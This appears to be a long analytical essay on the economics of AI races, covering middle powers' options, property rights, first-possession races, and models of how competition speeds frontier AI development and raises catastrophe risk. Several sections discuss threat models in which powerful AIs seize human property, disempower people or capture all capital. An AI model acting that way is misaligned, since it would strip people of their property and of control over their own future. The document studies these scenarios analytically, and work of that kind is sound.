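Forethought suggests that middle powers bargain with the United States, which needs their help to stay ahead of China. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes a more submissive option, in which a country commits fully to either the American or the Chinese system in exchange for guaranteed access. Both strategies rely on the stronger country keeping its word, which it might not do if it found another supplier or no longer needed an ally.

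Building a frontier model is the only strategy that avoids this dependence. In the interview with Reed, Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build one for about $500 billion over four years, and that each six months of delay adds about $100 billion. They would need roughly 3 million of Nvidia's advanced chips, and probably American AI to help write the code. The US government could withhold both, or retaliate with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence.

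Poor countries have fewer options. Many of their governments are already deep in debt and have little left for expensive AI programs, according to the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026). CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* says the necessary infrastructure often costs more than they can raise quickly, and recommends that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund help pay for it. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends "small AI", cheap tools for particular tasks, adapted to local languages. A year of faster adoption may be worth $7,900 to each person in these countries, but most of that gain would come many years from now, and few lenders would lend against it today.

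### What do states actually spend?

No government is known to spend anything close to a wartime share of national income on AI. Spending on military AI cannot exceed the total military budget, which is 3.1 percent of GDP in the United States and 1.7 percent in China, and most of that money pays for soldiers, ships and other ordinary costs.

Leicht's proposal is a more direct test. Germany, Japan, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, South Korea and Australia have a combined GDP of about $25 trillion, judging by SIPRI's figures. If they shared the cost of his $500 billion project, each would pay about 0.5 percent of its GDP a year for four years. They spent $502 billion on their militaries in 2025 alone. They could clearly afford the project, but Leicht told Reed that probably no treasury in the world would happily pay its share. He said this a week after the United States cut off foreign access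 to the best models.

This is partly because most countries can still buy very good AI cheaply, so they have no reason to show how much more they would pay. The United States has even less reason to, because its companies are already paying. Graylin expects them to invest $800 billion or more this year, about 2.6 percent of GDP and not far below the military budget of $954 billion. Most of that money comes from private investors who hope to profit.

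Middle powers may also doubt that they would get what they paid for. The project could fail or produce an outdated model, and it has no obvious customers. Each ally would benefit if the others paid, so each has a reason not to contribute. A government could believe that a lead was extremely valuable and still refuse to spend $500 billion on a small chance of getting one.

Leicht puts much of the blame on ignorance. Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* says that most of these countries have no plan to avoid being left behind and little motivation to make one, and Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* describes them as too unaware of what is coming to secure the chips and access they will need. But low spending would also make sense for a well-informed government that thought AI was unlikely to be decisive, so we can't tell from spending figures alone whether governments are unaware or unconvinced.

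Ukraine's history suggests that spending could rise suddenly. Russia had seized Crimea by 2016, yet Ukraine spent less than 4 percent of its GDP on the military that year, and reached 40 percent only after the full-scale invasion. Governments might likewise pay heavily for AI only once a rival had started using it against them. By then the money might buy much less, because they would have to catch up with a rival whose AI was speeding up its research.

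## How do property rights change what early access is worth?

A country has less to fear from falling behind in AI if its property is secure, meaning that it keeps what it owns and can still trade and invest with the leader. It should then pay less for a lead. But property rights also protect what the leader wins, and stronger protection of those gains makes a lead more valuable. Some things, such as minerals on the Moon, have no owner yet, and a rule that gives them to whoever arrives first can start a separate race to claim them.

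### When the losers keep what they own

In the two-country example, with its invented numbers, a country that had the AI alone took 60 from its rival. Suppose that treaties, courts or allies protect a share *s* of that wealth, where 0 means no protection and 1 means complete protection. (In the earlier formula for coercion, *s* was the share lost. Here it is the share kept safe.) A lone holder can then take only (1 − *s*) × 60, and each country's willingness to pay is

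g + (1 − s)t

| Security (*s*) | A lone holder takes | Willingness to pay | At a price of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 63 | Both buy and end with 53 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 33 | Neither buys and both keep 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Neither buys and both keep 100 |

At a price of 50, both countries stop buying once *s* is above about 0.22, so even weak protection can end this race. But a seller could respond by cutting the price. If *s* is 0.5 and the price is just under 33, both countries buy again and end with about 70 each.

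An unreliable promise helps less than the table suggests. Suppose a country has a 50 percent chance of keeping everything and a 50 percent chance of losing 60. With logarithmic utility, a country that expects its rival to buy would pay about 40 for the AI, compared with 33 if it faced a certain loss of 30.

Secure property rights also have limits, because the law protects a factory but not its market value. If a rival's AI designs much better cars, a carmaker keeps its factory but loses its customers. Few people would want a law against that, since the customers gain. But if those customers live abroad, the carmaker's country still ends up poorer. Suppose a lone holder takes 20 of the 60 in the example by force and the other 40 by winning customers. Complete protection against force would then lower willingness to pay only to 43. Workers are in a similar position, because their most valuable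 asset is often their skills, and nobody can guarantee what an employer will pay for those skills.

A country can also lose political influence while its citizens keep everything they own. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculate that if the US economy had grown by 1.5 percent a year between 1950 and 2020, instead of about 3 percent, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's. Slower growth would not have taken any American's property, but the United States could not have paid for its present military. Property may then become less safe too, because a weaker country has less power to object when a foreign government taxes or seizes its citizens' assets.

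### Owning part of the leader

A country that can't be sure of winning can buy shares in the likely winners. Suppose each country in the example owns half of whatever the other gains from a lead, and the whole 60 moves through ordinary competition. The country that falls behind loses 60 but gets 30 back through its shares, while the lone holder pays out 30. Each country's willingness to pay falls from 63 to 33, the same as when *s* was 0.5.

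Shares can insure a country against losing its customers, which the law does not cover. If 40 of the 60 comes from winning customers, complete protection against force together with these half shares would lower willingness to pay to 23. But shares are also property, so they can't insure a country against losing a war. A leader willing to seize land or factories can also cancel foreigners' shares, and then willingness to pay goes back up to 63.

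Share prices already include the profits that investors expect, so a country that buys shares as insurance loses money if AI disappoints. It also has to own shares in all the likely winners, because it can't know which one will lead, and shares in many of them have been hard to buy. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with the economist Philip Trammell, discusses how returns increasingly come from privately held companies, which puts them out of reach of people who can invest only through the stock market. If OpenAI and Anthropic go public, more people will be able to insure themselves, but any new shares the developers sell will also give them more money to race with.

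In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to keep increasing inequality until the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors own almost everything. (This Patel is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not the chip analyst.) If they are right, owning a developer early could matter far more than using its models early. But that much concentrated wealth would tempt governments to take some of it. Trammell and Patel suggest heavy taxes on wealth and inheritance, and foreign shareholders would have no vote on such taxes.

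### Who keeps the winnings?

A lead is worth more if rivals can't copy it. Developers protect their leads with secrecy, patents and security for their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it, just as anyone can run an open-weight model.

In the two-country example, suppose a country that doesn't buy the AI can copy it after three months instead of a year. If every gain and loss shrinks in proportion, the buyer's own gain falls from 3 to 0.75 and the shifted wealth from 60 to 15. The most the buyer would pay then drops from 63 to about 16.

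Stronger property rights can either ease or intensify the race. Germany would have less reason to pay for a lead if its companies could be sure of keeping their factories and their access to American customers, while a guarantee that nobody would copy their models would give American developers more reason to pay for one.

Copying also weakens the incentive to build anything at all, which is why firms in Doraszelski's model of a research race did too little research when copying was free. Sharing some of the gains can still make a race less intense, but theft is a wasteful way to share them because both the thieves and those guarding against them spend resources. Open release shares the gains without that waste, but a developer that expects to give its AI model away has little to gain from paying for a lead.

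Patents give an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time. Azoulay and colleagues doubted that patents would protect AI developers for long, but that could change if AI starts producing many inventions. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a leader in AI could file broad patents on an unprecedented scale and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

### Racing for something nobody owns

Barzel (1968), in *Optimal timing of innovations*, analyzed what happens when people compete to be first to claim an invention. Suppose it costs *C* to develop, and would then bring benefits of *B* a year forever. The yearly benefits are growing at a rate *k*, perhaps because the economy is growing, and the interest rate is *r*. Waiting another year saves the interest on the development cost, which is *rC*, but loses that year's benefits. It is therefore best to wait until

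B = rC

Now suppose that whoever develops the invention first owns all of its benefits forever. At interest rate *r*, a stream of payments that starts at *B* and grows at rate *k* is worth *B*/(*r* − *k*). Anyone who waits for the best date will find that a rival has already claimed the invention. Rivals therefore keep moving earlier, until owning the invention is worth only what it costs to develop. This happens when

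B = (r − k)C

If the invention costs 100, the interest rate is 5 percent and its annual benefits grow at 3 percent, the best time to develop it is when it would bring in 5 a year. Competitors racing to be first develop it when it brings in only 2 a year, which is about 30 years too early. If everyone had waited until the best date, the invention would have been worth 150 more than it cost. Discounted back to the date when the racers develop it, that gain is worth about 33, and racing eliminates all of it.

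The table shows how many years too early the race would produce the invention at other rates.

| Yearly growth in benefits | Interest rate of 5% | Interest rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 3% | 30.5 years | 11.9 years |
| 4% | 40.2 years | 12.8 years |

These figures are not estimates for AI, because the model assumes that the invention costs the same whenever someone develops it, whereas a given level of AI gets cheaper to build every year. If the cost halved every year, the same calculation at 5 percent interest and 3 percent growth would have the race produce the invention about 5 years too early instead of 30.

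In the model, the race brings the invention too early partly because the winner keeps every benefit. If the winner kept only 40 percent and the rest went to customers and imitators, a race at these rates would produce the invention at exactly the right time. With a smaller share, the invention would come too late. Users have kept most of AI's value so far, so the hope of commercial profit may not be bringing AI too early. The model fits better where the winner can keep nearly everything, as with land.

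Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* applies Barzel's reasoning to a plot of land in the American West. A farmer's labor and equipment earn 200 a year in the East. What they could earn on the empty western plot rises by 10 a year, so the farmer should move in the year it reaches 200. But if the first person to occupy the plot owns it forever, somebody will move a year early, because that costs only 10, and somebody else will then move two years early to beat them. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the winner arrives ten years early, when the land earns only 100 a year, and the early losses cancel out all the later gains.

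A time-limited right would reduce the rush. If the claim expired ten years after the best date for moving, a farmer would arrive at most about five years early. For land, Haddock would rather have the government claim it first and auction it when it becomes useful. The United States has done roughly this with minerals under its coastal waters. Bidders pay the government for the land's future value, so they gain nothing by occupying it early. But a government can't auction an invention that nobody has thought of yet, so inventors still need the reward of a temporary patent.

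An auction also needs an owner everyone recognizes, and countries have no government above them to act as one. Haddock points out that if a government can get richer by claiming unowned territory, other governments will compete to claim it first. He thinks "mightiest possession" explains more of history than first possession. American Indians had occupied the western land long before the farmers, but US law didn't recognize them as its owners.

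The high seas and space could produce similar races. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country or company with a lead in AI might build huge solar farms there before others could object. It might also buy up rare minerals or good sites for power plants before others understood their value. Ordinary property rights don't protect rivals against this, because the rivals don't lose anything they already own.

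Suppose the two countries in the example would share 40 of unclaimed wealth equally if they reached it together, but a country that alone had the AI could take it all. Having the AI would then be worth an extra 20 to each country, whatever its rival did. Even if existing property were completely secure, each country would be willing to pay 23 instead of 3.

Respect for property can even encourage such a grab. Haddock argues that courts should usually uphold long-recognized titles, however people first got them, because owners won't invest in land they might lose. A leader that expects others to respect its claims later has more reason to make them now.

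### Could property survive much more capable AI?

Everyone who relies on shares, savings or land assumes that property rights will last. Much more capable AI could end those rights if either a leading government or the AIs themselves stopped respecting them.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs with lasting goals should be able to earn wages, make contracts and own things, because this would make human property safer. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. Under this system, if a group of powerful AIs took everything from humans, weaker AIs would fear that they were next. They might stop working and investing, and even the powerful AIs would have less to buy.

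Assadi compares this with Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and Alaska couldn't stop them. He thinks they hold back mainly because Americans would no longer trust that their own property was safe. He cites the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish most private property between 1918 and 1921 as evidence of the damage seizures can do. He says in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 interview with Daniel Filan, that industrial output fell by 80 percent. This is weak evidence about the effect of abolishing property alone, because Russia was also fighting a civil war.

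Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar proposal, to let AIs own property and make contracts. They argue that under current law, humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, and that these rights would give both sides something to gain from peace. But Assadi told Filan that their proposal assumes AIs will want to hire people, while his doesn't. He thinks people could live entirely off their investments and still be safe.

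Filan doubted that the comparison with Alaska would hold once humans produced nothing. Alaskans are much like other Americans, so an attack on them would worry everyone. AIs could instead distinguish between those who work and those who don't, and working AIs would have no reason to feel threatened. Assadi replied that newer AIs will eventually make today's working AIs useless too, so an AI that expects this will want a rule that protects the savings of those who no longer work.

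Filan also pointed out that people kill pigs without worrying that more capable beings might one day treat people the same way. Assadi answered that people, unlike pigs, can understand and keep agreements. He compared humans to someone selling ice cream on a beach, who doesn't understand Amazon's software or corporate structure but is in no danger of losing the stand to Amazon.

Filan also raised the possibility of a chain reaction, in which each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of trying to take human property, and others might follow once one had succeeded. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is 63 percent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but suggested that AIs might police each other to protect the system they all relied on.

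In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi thinks the whole discussion assumes too much about property rights. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Zvi expects that if AIs could own property, they would end up with nearly all of it even without theft. If people still held too much, he would expect AIs to take human property while respecting each other's. He says stronger groups have often done this to wealthy groups that had little power.

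Assadi accepts that AIs will own most property, but he thinks they are unlikely to unite against humans. If AIs arrive gradually and work alongside people in many different organizations, "AIs against humans" won't be the obvious way to divide the world. However, his main historical example supports Zvi's view. The United States took the Cherokees' land in the 1830s, and white Americans kept trusting their own property rights. Assadi says taking the land was still a mistake that hurt the United States, because other tribes stopped trusting American treaties.

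The alternative he considers economically rational, though not just, was Thomas Jefferson's plan. The Cherokees would have received tools and training in modern farming, which needed perhaps a tenth as much land, and given up most of their remaining land in a partly forced sale. They would have survived, but their property would hardly have been secure. Leaving aside the tools and training, this is like setting *s* at 0.1 in the two-country example, where each country would still pay 57 to avoid that outcome.

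Assadi's argument also depends on AI improving slowly enough for many AIs to become part of the economy. If a single AI quickly outgrew everyone else, it wouldn't need anyone's trust. He puts the chance of an explosion in AI capabilities driven by software alone at 5 to 10 percent. In the AXRP interview, he guesses that the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or slavery would be 5 to 10 percent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

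### What if nobody can enforce the rules?

Assadi relies on AIs wanting to keep a legal system. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) starts from the harsher assumption that a superintelligent AI cares nothing for people and takes whatever it profits from taking. If people can punish theft, and doing so leaves them better off than tolerating it, the AI will buy what it needs. If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move to a rival's territory, which gives each AI a reason to take less so that people will stay.

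An AI without rivals might still hold back, for the same reason that a dictator taxes farmers instead of stealing their seed. Suppose it can take 100 from people this year, which would leave them so poor and discouraged that it could get only 10 in each later year. If it takes 40 instead, they will keep producing enough for it to take 40 every year. Let *δ* be the value today of one unit received next year. Taxing is at least as good as taking everything if

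δ(100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40

This means *δ* must be at least two-thirds. Thompson thinks an AI would easily be patient enough, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that making AIs short-sighted, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could encourage them to take everything at once.

Even an AI with only one chance to take from people might pay them instead, because they could produce just enough to live on and refuse to make more until it paid in advance. Thompson bases this case on Peter Leeson's research on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish, can't escape and can't get to care about the future.

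Thompson's argument gives some reason to expect that people will survive, but much less to expect that their property will be secure. People keep what they own only if they can punish theft or withhold their work. If the AI taxes them, they keep only enough to go on producing. The argument also depends on people making something that the AI can't get more cheaply without them. Thompson answers that an AI would have better uses for its time than mining zinc. But Paul Crowley, whom Zvi quotes, asks why anyone would employ him if AI could do everything he does better, faster and "for less than it costs me to eat".

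The same reasoning applies to a leading country and its rivals. Assadi recounts how the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their fields into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the population instead. A country that leads in AI will also have a reason to let other countries keep their property while it needs their factories and workers. That reason weakens as robots replace them, so property could become less secure just as a lead in AI gives a country more power.

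Paying for a lead makes little sense, however, if the AIs themselves might take everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a scenario in which AI captures all physical capital and sets people's incomes, perhaps at zero. The country that got the AI first would then lose its property along with everyone else. Buying early would no longer protect the 60 in the example, so a country would pay at most its own gain of 3, unless it believed it could control AI more easily than its rival could.

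## How much faster does a race go than a common rule would allow?

A developer that rushes to build dangerous AI puts its rivals at risk as well as itself. If it cares only about its own profits, it will ignore the risk to others, which is called a hazard externality. It will also hurry because it wants to finish first. A common rule, meaning a binding limit on every competitor's pace of development, would deal with both problems. In one recent model, three racing developers go nearly four times as fast as they would choose to under such a rule, though that figure depends heavily on assumptions nobody can yet check.

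*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus precaution wins, and the less precaution it took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Suppose skill can vary as much as precaution can, no team knows how skilled anyone is, and each thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If two teams thought a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, they would take every precaution and the chance would fall to zero. If they thought it just as bad but knew everyone's skill, the chance would rise to 67 percent, because teams that know they are close take fewer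 precautions.

### From computing power to catastrophe

Armstrong and colleagues left out dates, so we can't use their model to estimate how much sooner a race would finish. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a takeoff that starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each developer's computing power doubles every six months. The developer divides it between serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. A racing developer puts 50 percent into capability research and 5 percent into safety.

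Capability research gets faster as AI improves, because AI does more of the work. With the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start. Quadrupling the computing power only doubles the speed. If 50 percent of computing power goes into research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and half of the progress comes in the last three.

If a developer instead puts a share *x* of its computing power into capability research throughout, the takeoff lasts *T* months, where

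2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)

Cutting research from 50 to 25 percent adds only about four months because, although the developer makes less progress at first, it reaches the later stages with more computing power.

Meanwhile, safety researchers learn how to make AI less dangerous, and a year of their work cuts the danger at every later stage by 64 percent. The danger has two sources, which contribute equally when AI advances at full speed. Having AI of a given capability adds some risk every month, and training a more capable AI adds further risk because nobody knows in advance how it will behave. A slower takeoff gives researchers more time to learn before each advance, but leaves the world exposed to unsafe AI for longer.

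Gan sums the monthly danger into a cumulative hazard, *H*, which makes the probability of catastrophe 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, *H* is 1.39 and the probability is 75 percent. Another month of delay would lower *H* by about 0.11 through extra knowledge and raise it by about 0.03 through longer exposure. The net reduction is 0.083, which Gan expresses as 8.3 percent a month. The extra month would raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 25 percent to about 27 percent.

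### Why a racing developer won't wait

Developers will accept the extra month only if they gain more from it than they lose. In the model, a catastrophe would leave all three with nothing. If they avoid one, each keeps a business of equal value, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times as much. A developer that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

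Suppose one of the three developers delays by a month. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, waiting costs it 0.25 percent of its expected earnings. Its chance of winning the prize also falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it another 2.5 percent. But a delay by one developer cuts the hazard by only a third as much as a delay by all three. The developer will therefore accept the delay only if a month's delay by all three would cut the hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

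Under a common rule, all the developers slow down together, so none falls behind. The hazard falls by the full amount, and the only loss is the 0.25 percent from waiting. The developers would keep agreeing to go slower until another month of delay saved no more than that.

The table shows where this leads. The two middle rows are imaginary cases, each of which removes one reason to hurry.

| | Hazard cut needed to accept another month | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
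|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each developer counts all the risk it adds, but still competes for the prize | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

A research share of 0.06 percent can still support a lot of research, because computing power keeps doubling. After 69 months, a developer has about 2,900 times as much computing power as it started with, so 0.06 percent is more than three times what a racing developer used for research at the start. This growth is an assumption of the model, and investors might buy far fewer chips if developers did so little research with them.

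A milder rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months would achieve much less. The best such rule would give a takeoff of 30 months and a 47 percent risk. Most of the benefit in the table comes from delay beyond the first 12 months.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

Without a prize for speed, a developer would accept any month's delay that cut the hazard by at least 0.75 percent. That is the 0.25 percent loss from waiting, multiplied by three because the developer ignores the benefit to its two rivals. A racing developer requires a cut of at least 8.3 percent, and in the model the race accounts for the additional 7.5 percentage points.

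Racing raises the probability of catastrophe by about 69 percentage points, and the prize's share of that increase depends on what we remove first. If we first take away the reward for speed, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which removes 91 percent of the increase. If we first make each developer count all the risk it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and taking away the reward then removes only the last 39 percent of the increase. The prize's share averages 65 percent across the two orders.

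The order in which the two causes, ignored harm and the prize, are counted matters because their effects multiply. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the harm gives every private reason to hurry, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the harm. The race would be much slower with only one of these causes.

The prize also explains less of the gap when AI is less dangerous. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25 percent risk at full speed, which a common rule would lower to 3.8 percent. The prize then accounts for 69 percent of the gap if we remove it first and 20 percent if we remove it second. The average is 44 percent, which makes the hazard externality the larger cause.

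Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then chose the strength of contest that would make this their best choice. The 7.5 percent is what the other motives in the model left unexplained. None of these shares comes from observing how developers respond to a prize.

The assumed share is realistic, since the chip analyst Patel estimates that developers already use more than half of their computing power for research. But they may do so for reasons the model leaves out, such as winning customers during the takeoff or wanting to be first for the sake of safety. If such motives matter, the model overstates the prize's role.

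### What the 69 months rests on

The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments about a scenario, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The assumption that safety research works well is also a judgment. Gan set the productivity of that research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure, and developers wouldn't slow down even under a common rule.

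The length of the takeoff also makes a big difference. The table keeps the strength of the contest fixed and varies how long the takeoff would last if developers put 50 percent of their computing power into research.

| Takeoff at 50% research | Takeoff in a race | Takeoff under a common rule | How many times as fast the race is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 7 months | 63 months | 9.0 |
| 12 months | 9 months | 65 months | 6.9 |
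| 18 months | 18 months | 69 months | 3.8 |
| 24 months | 26 months | 74 months | 2.8 |
| 36 months | 39 months | 84 months | 2.1 |

The pace under a common rule changes much less than the pace of a race, because the rule is meant to give safety researchers time to learn, and they need at least five years however quickly AI could advance.

If the takeoff at 50 percent research would last less than about 13 months, 50 percent is never a developer's best choice, however strong or weak the contest. When the same total danger falls within fewer months, each month is more dangerous, so getting through them quickly avoids more danger. A developer whose rivals chose 50 percent would then do better either by racing as hard as it could or by almost stopping. In the first two rows of the table, racing developers put everything except their safety research into making AI more capable, so they finish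 in less than 9 and 12 months. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months, so the problem affects much of the range that its forecasters consider likely.

The calculation also doesn't work if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. A month's delay then has so little benefit that discounting and the hazard externality alone would push developers past 50 percent research, leaving nothing to attribute to the prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so their figures should be lower than the model's, but anyone who thinks the full-speed risk is that low can't use Gan's split between the two causes.

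The case for some common delay is stronger. Even with a 5 percent risk at full speed, developers who slowed down together would gain from going a little slower than the racing pace. Starting from that pace, another month's delay would avert 0.31 percent of hazard, slightly more than the 0.25 percent they would lose by waiting.

Gan's common rule maximizes only what developers expect to earn at the end of the takeoff. It leaves out customers, who would wait longer for better AI, and everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe. The best rule for society could set a faster or slower pace than Gan's.

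### Do more competitors make the race faster?

In Gan's model, each extra rival makes the other developers race harder, because there are more rivals to take the prize from and each developer bears a smaller share of the harm it causes. By contrast, in the patent races that Loury modeled, each extra rival made the others invest slightly less.

| Number of developers | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
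|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

With four developers, research has already reached the highest share the model allows, because the other 5 percent goes to safety. A fifth developer therefore can't make the race any faster.

These figures assume that the total danger at a given pace is the same for any number of developers. If each new developer added its own danger, the reward for speed would be strongest with three developers and weaker with more, so the first three might slow down when a fourth joined. The overall risk would still rise with each added developer, up to the five that Gan tested, because the number of dangerous projects would grow.

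Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, they shift resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part (University of Chicago Harris School, 2026). A firm that drops out gives up its chance of winning and remains exposed to whatever its rivals build. This could explain why some executives warn that AI may be disastrous while spending billions of dollars to build it. They might also sincerely want regulation that slows every firm, since they expect the race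 to harm them.

Giving each firm more money and computing power always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the market is above the critical size. In a market with fewer firms than that, some of the extra goes into safety and the risk can fall, while in a more crowded market the risk rises. Whether limiting computing power reduces the risk therefore depends on how many developers there are.

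Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm credibly commits to going slower, its rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, however, one developer's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

### Could rivals hold back without a rule?

In Gan's model, developers choose one research share for the whole takeoff and can't react to each other, whereas real developers watch their rivals and can change their plans. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if every competitor also paused.

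In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without outside enforcement. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, but not before. A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* as its own AI improves and shrinks at a lower rate *β* as its rival's improves.

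Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger as a single number, the constant hazard that would make racing exactly as costly as the changing hazard the firms really face. They compare this number with two thresholds:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

In one example, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the hazard thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a slowdown. Profits grow faster when both race than when both keep pace with safety research, and the hazard is too small to outweigh the extra profit. The firms wouldn't want a common rule either.

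If the hazard is above 1, perpetual racing is no longer stable. The danger depends only on the more advanced AI, and the leader controls how advanced that AI is until its rival catches up. The leader would rather slow down for a while and be safe, even if its rival kept racing and narrowed the gap.

Between the thresholds, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Suppose the hazard is 0.9. On the paper's scale, two evenly matched firms are each worth 0.40 if both hold back and 0.345 if both race. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it is worth only 0.340. Each firm therefore does best by matching what it expects its rival to do.

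This is different from the two-country example, in which each country wanted the AI whatever its rival did. Each firm in this middle range needs a good reason to believe that the other will slow down too, rather than a rule that forces it to act against its own interests.

Even firms that would otherwise cooperate may race if safety research is already far behind. Waiting for it to catch up would mean giving up years of growth while still facing the risks of existing AI, so a leader in that position keeps going. A slowdown that would work early on may therefore be impossible later.

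Secrecy also makes cooperation harder. If each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, a firm can secretly speed up and build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. At a moderate level of danger, the firms can hold back only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models could help a rival learn of a speed-up sooner.

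Armstrong and colleagues found that information had the opposite effect. The teams in their model choose their precautions once, so they can use information about a rival only to judge how close the race is. When firms can respond to each other, being visible also means that a rival will notice and retaliate. Frontier developers release models every few months and watch each other's releases closely, so the assumption that firms can respond seems more realistic.

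Trust matters even when firms can detect each other's moves. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm can't restart once it has stopped, and that each firm suspects its rival might be a fanatic who will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster is certain. With moderate trust they may stop immediately or never, and with high trust they almost always stop. Faster detection can initially make things worse at moderate trust, because each firm would then rather wait to see its rival stop first.

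Neither paper estimates where the real competition lies. That would require knowing how dangerous developers think racing is, how much profit they would give up by slowing down, and how much they know about each other's research. Both models also assume that firms know all the risks and agree on them, and developers who disagreed about the danger might behave differently.

### How people behaved in a laboratory race

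In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy.

In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and after that had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. This was more likely the more often they had chosen unsafe development. For a winner who had always chosen it, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

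| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices | Expected points each if both always chose unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 64.0% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 27 |
| 90% | 138 | 56.4% | 7 |

(The percentages leave out first-round choices and three of the participants. The expected points assume nine rounds, the average length under these rules.)

Two players who always chose safe development could expect 59 points each. At the highest risk, that was far more than they could expect if both always chose unsafe, yet people chose unsafe more than half the time. One reason is that a tiny lead won the whole prize. Against a rival who always played safe, one unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win, and it raised a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99 points even in the 90 percent group.

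Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. The 10 percent group, which they added later, chose the unsafe option significantly more often than the other two. People's willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict how they played.

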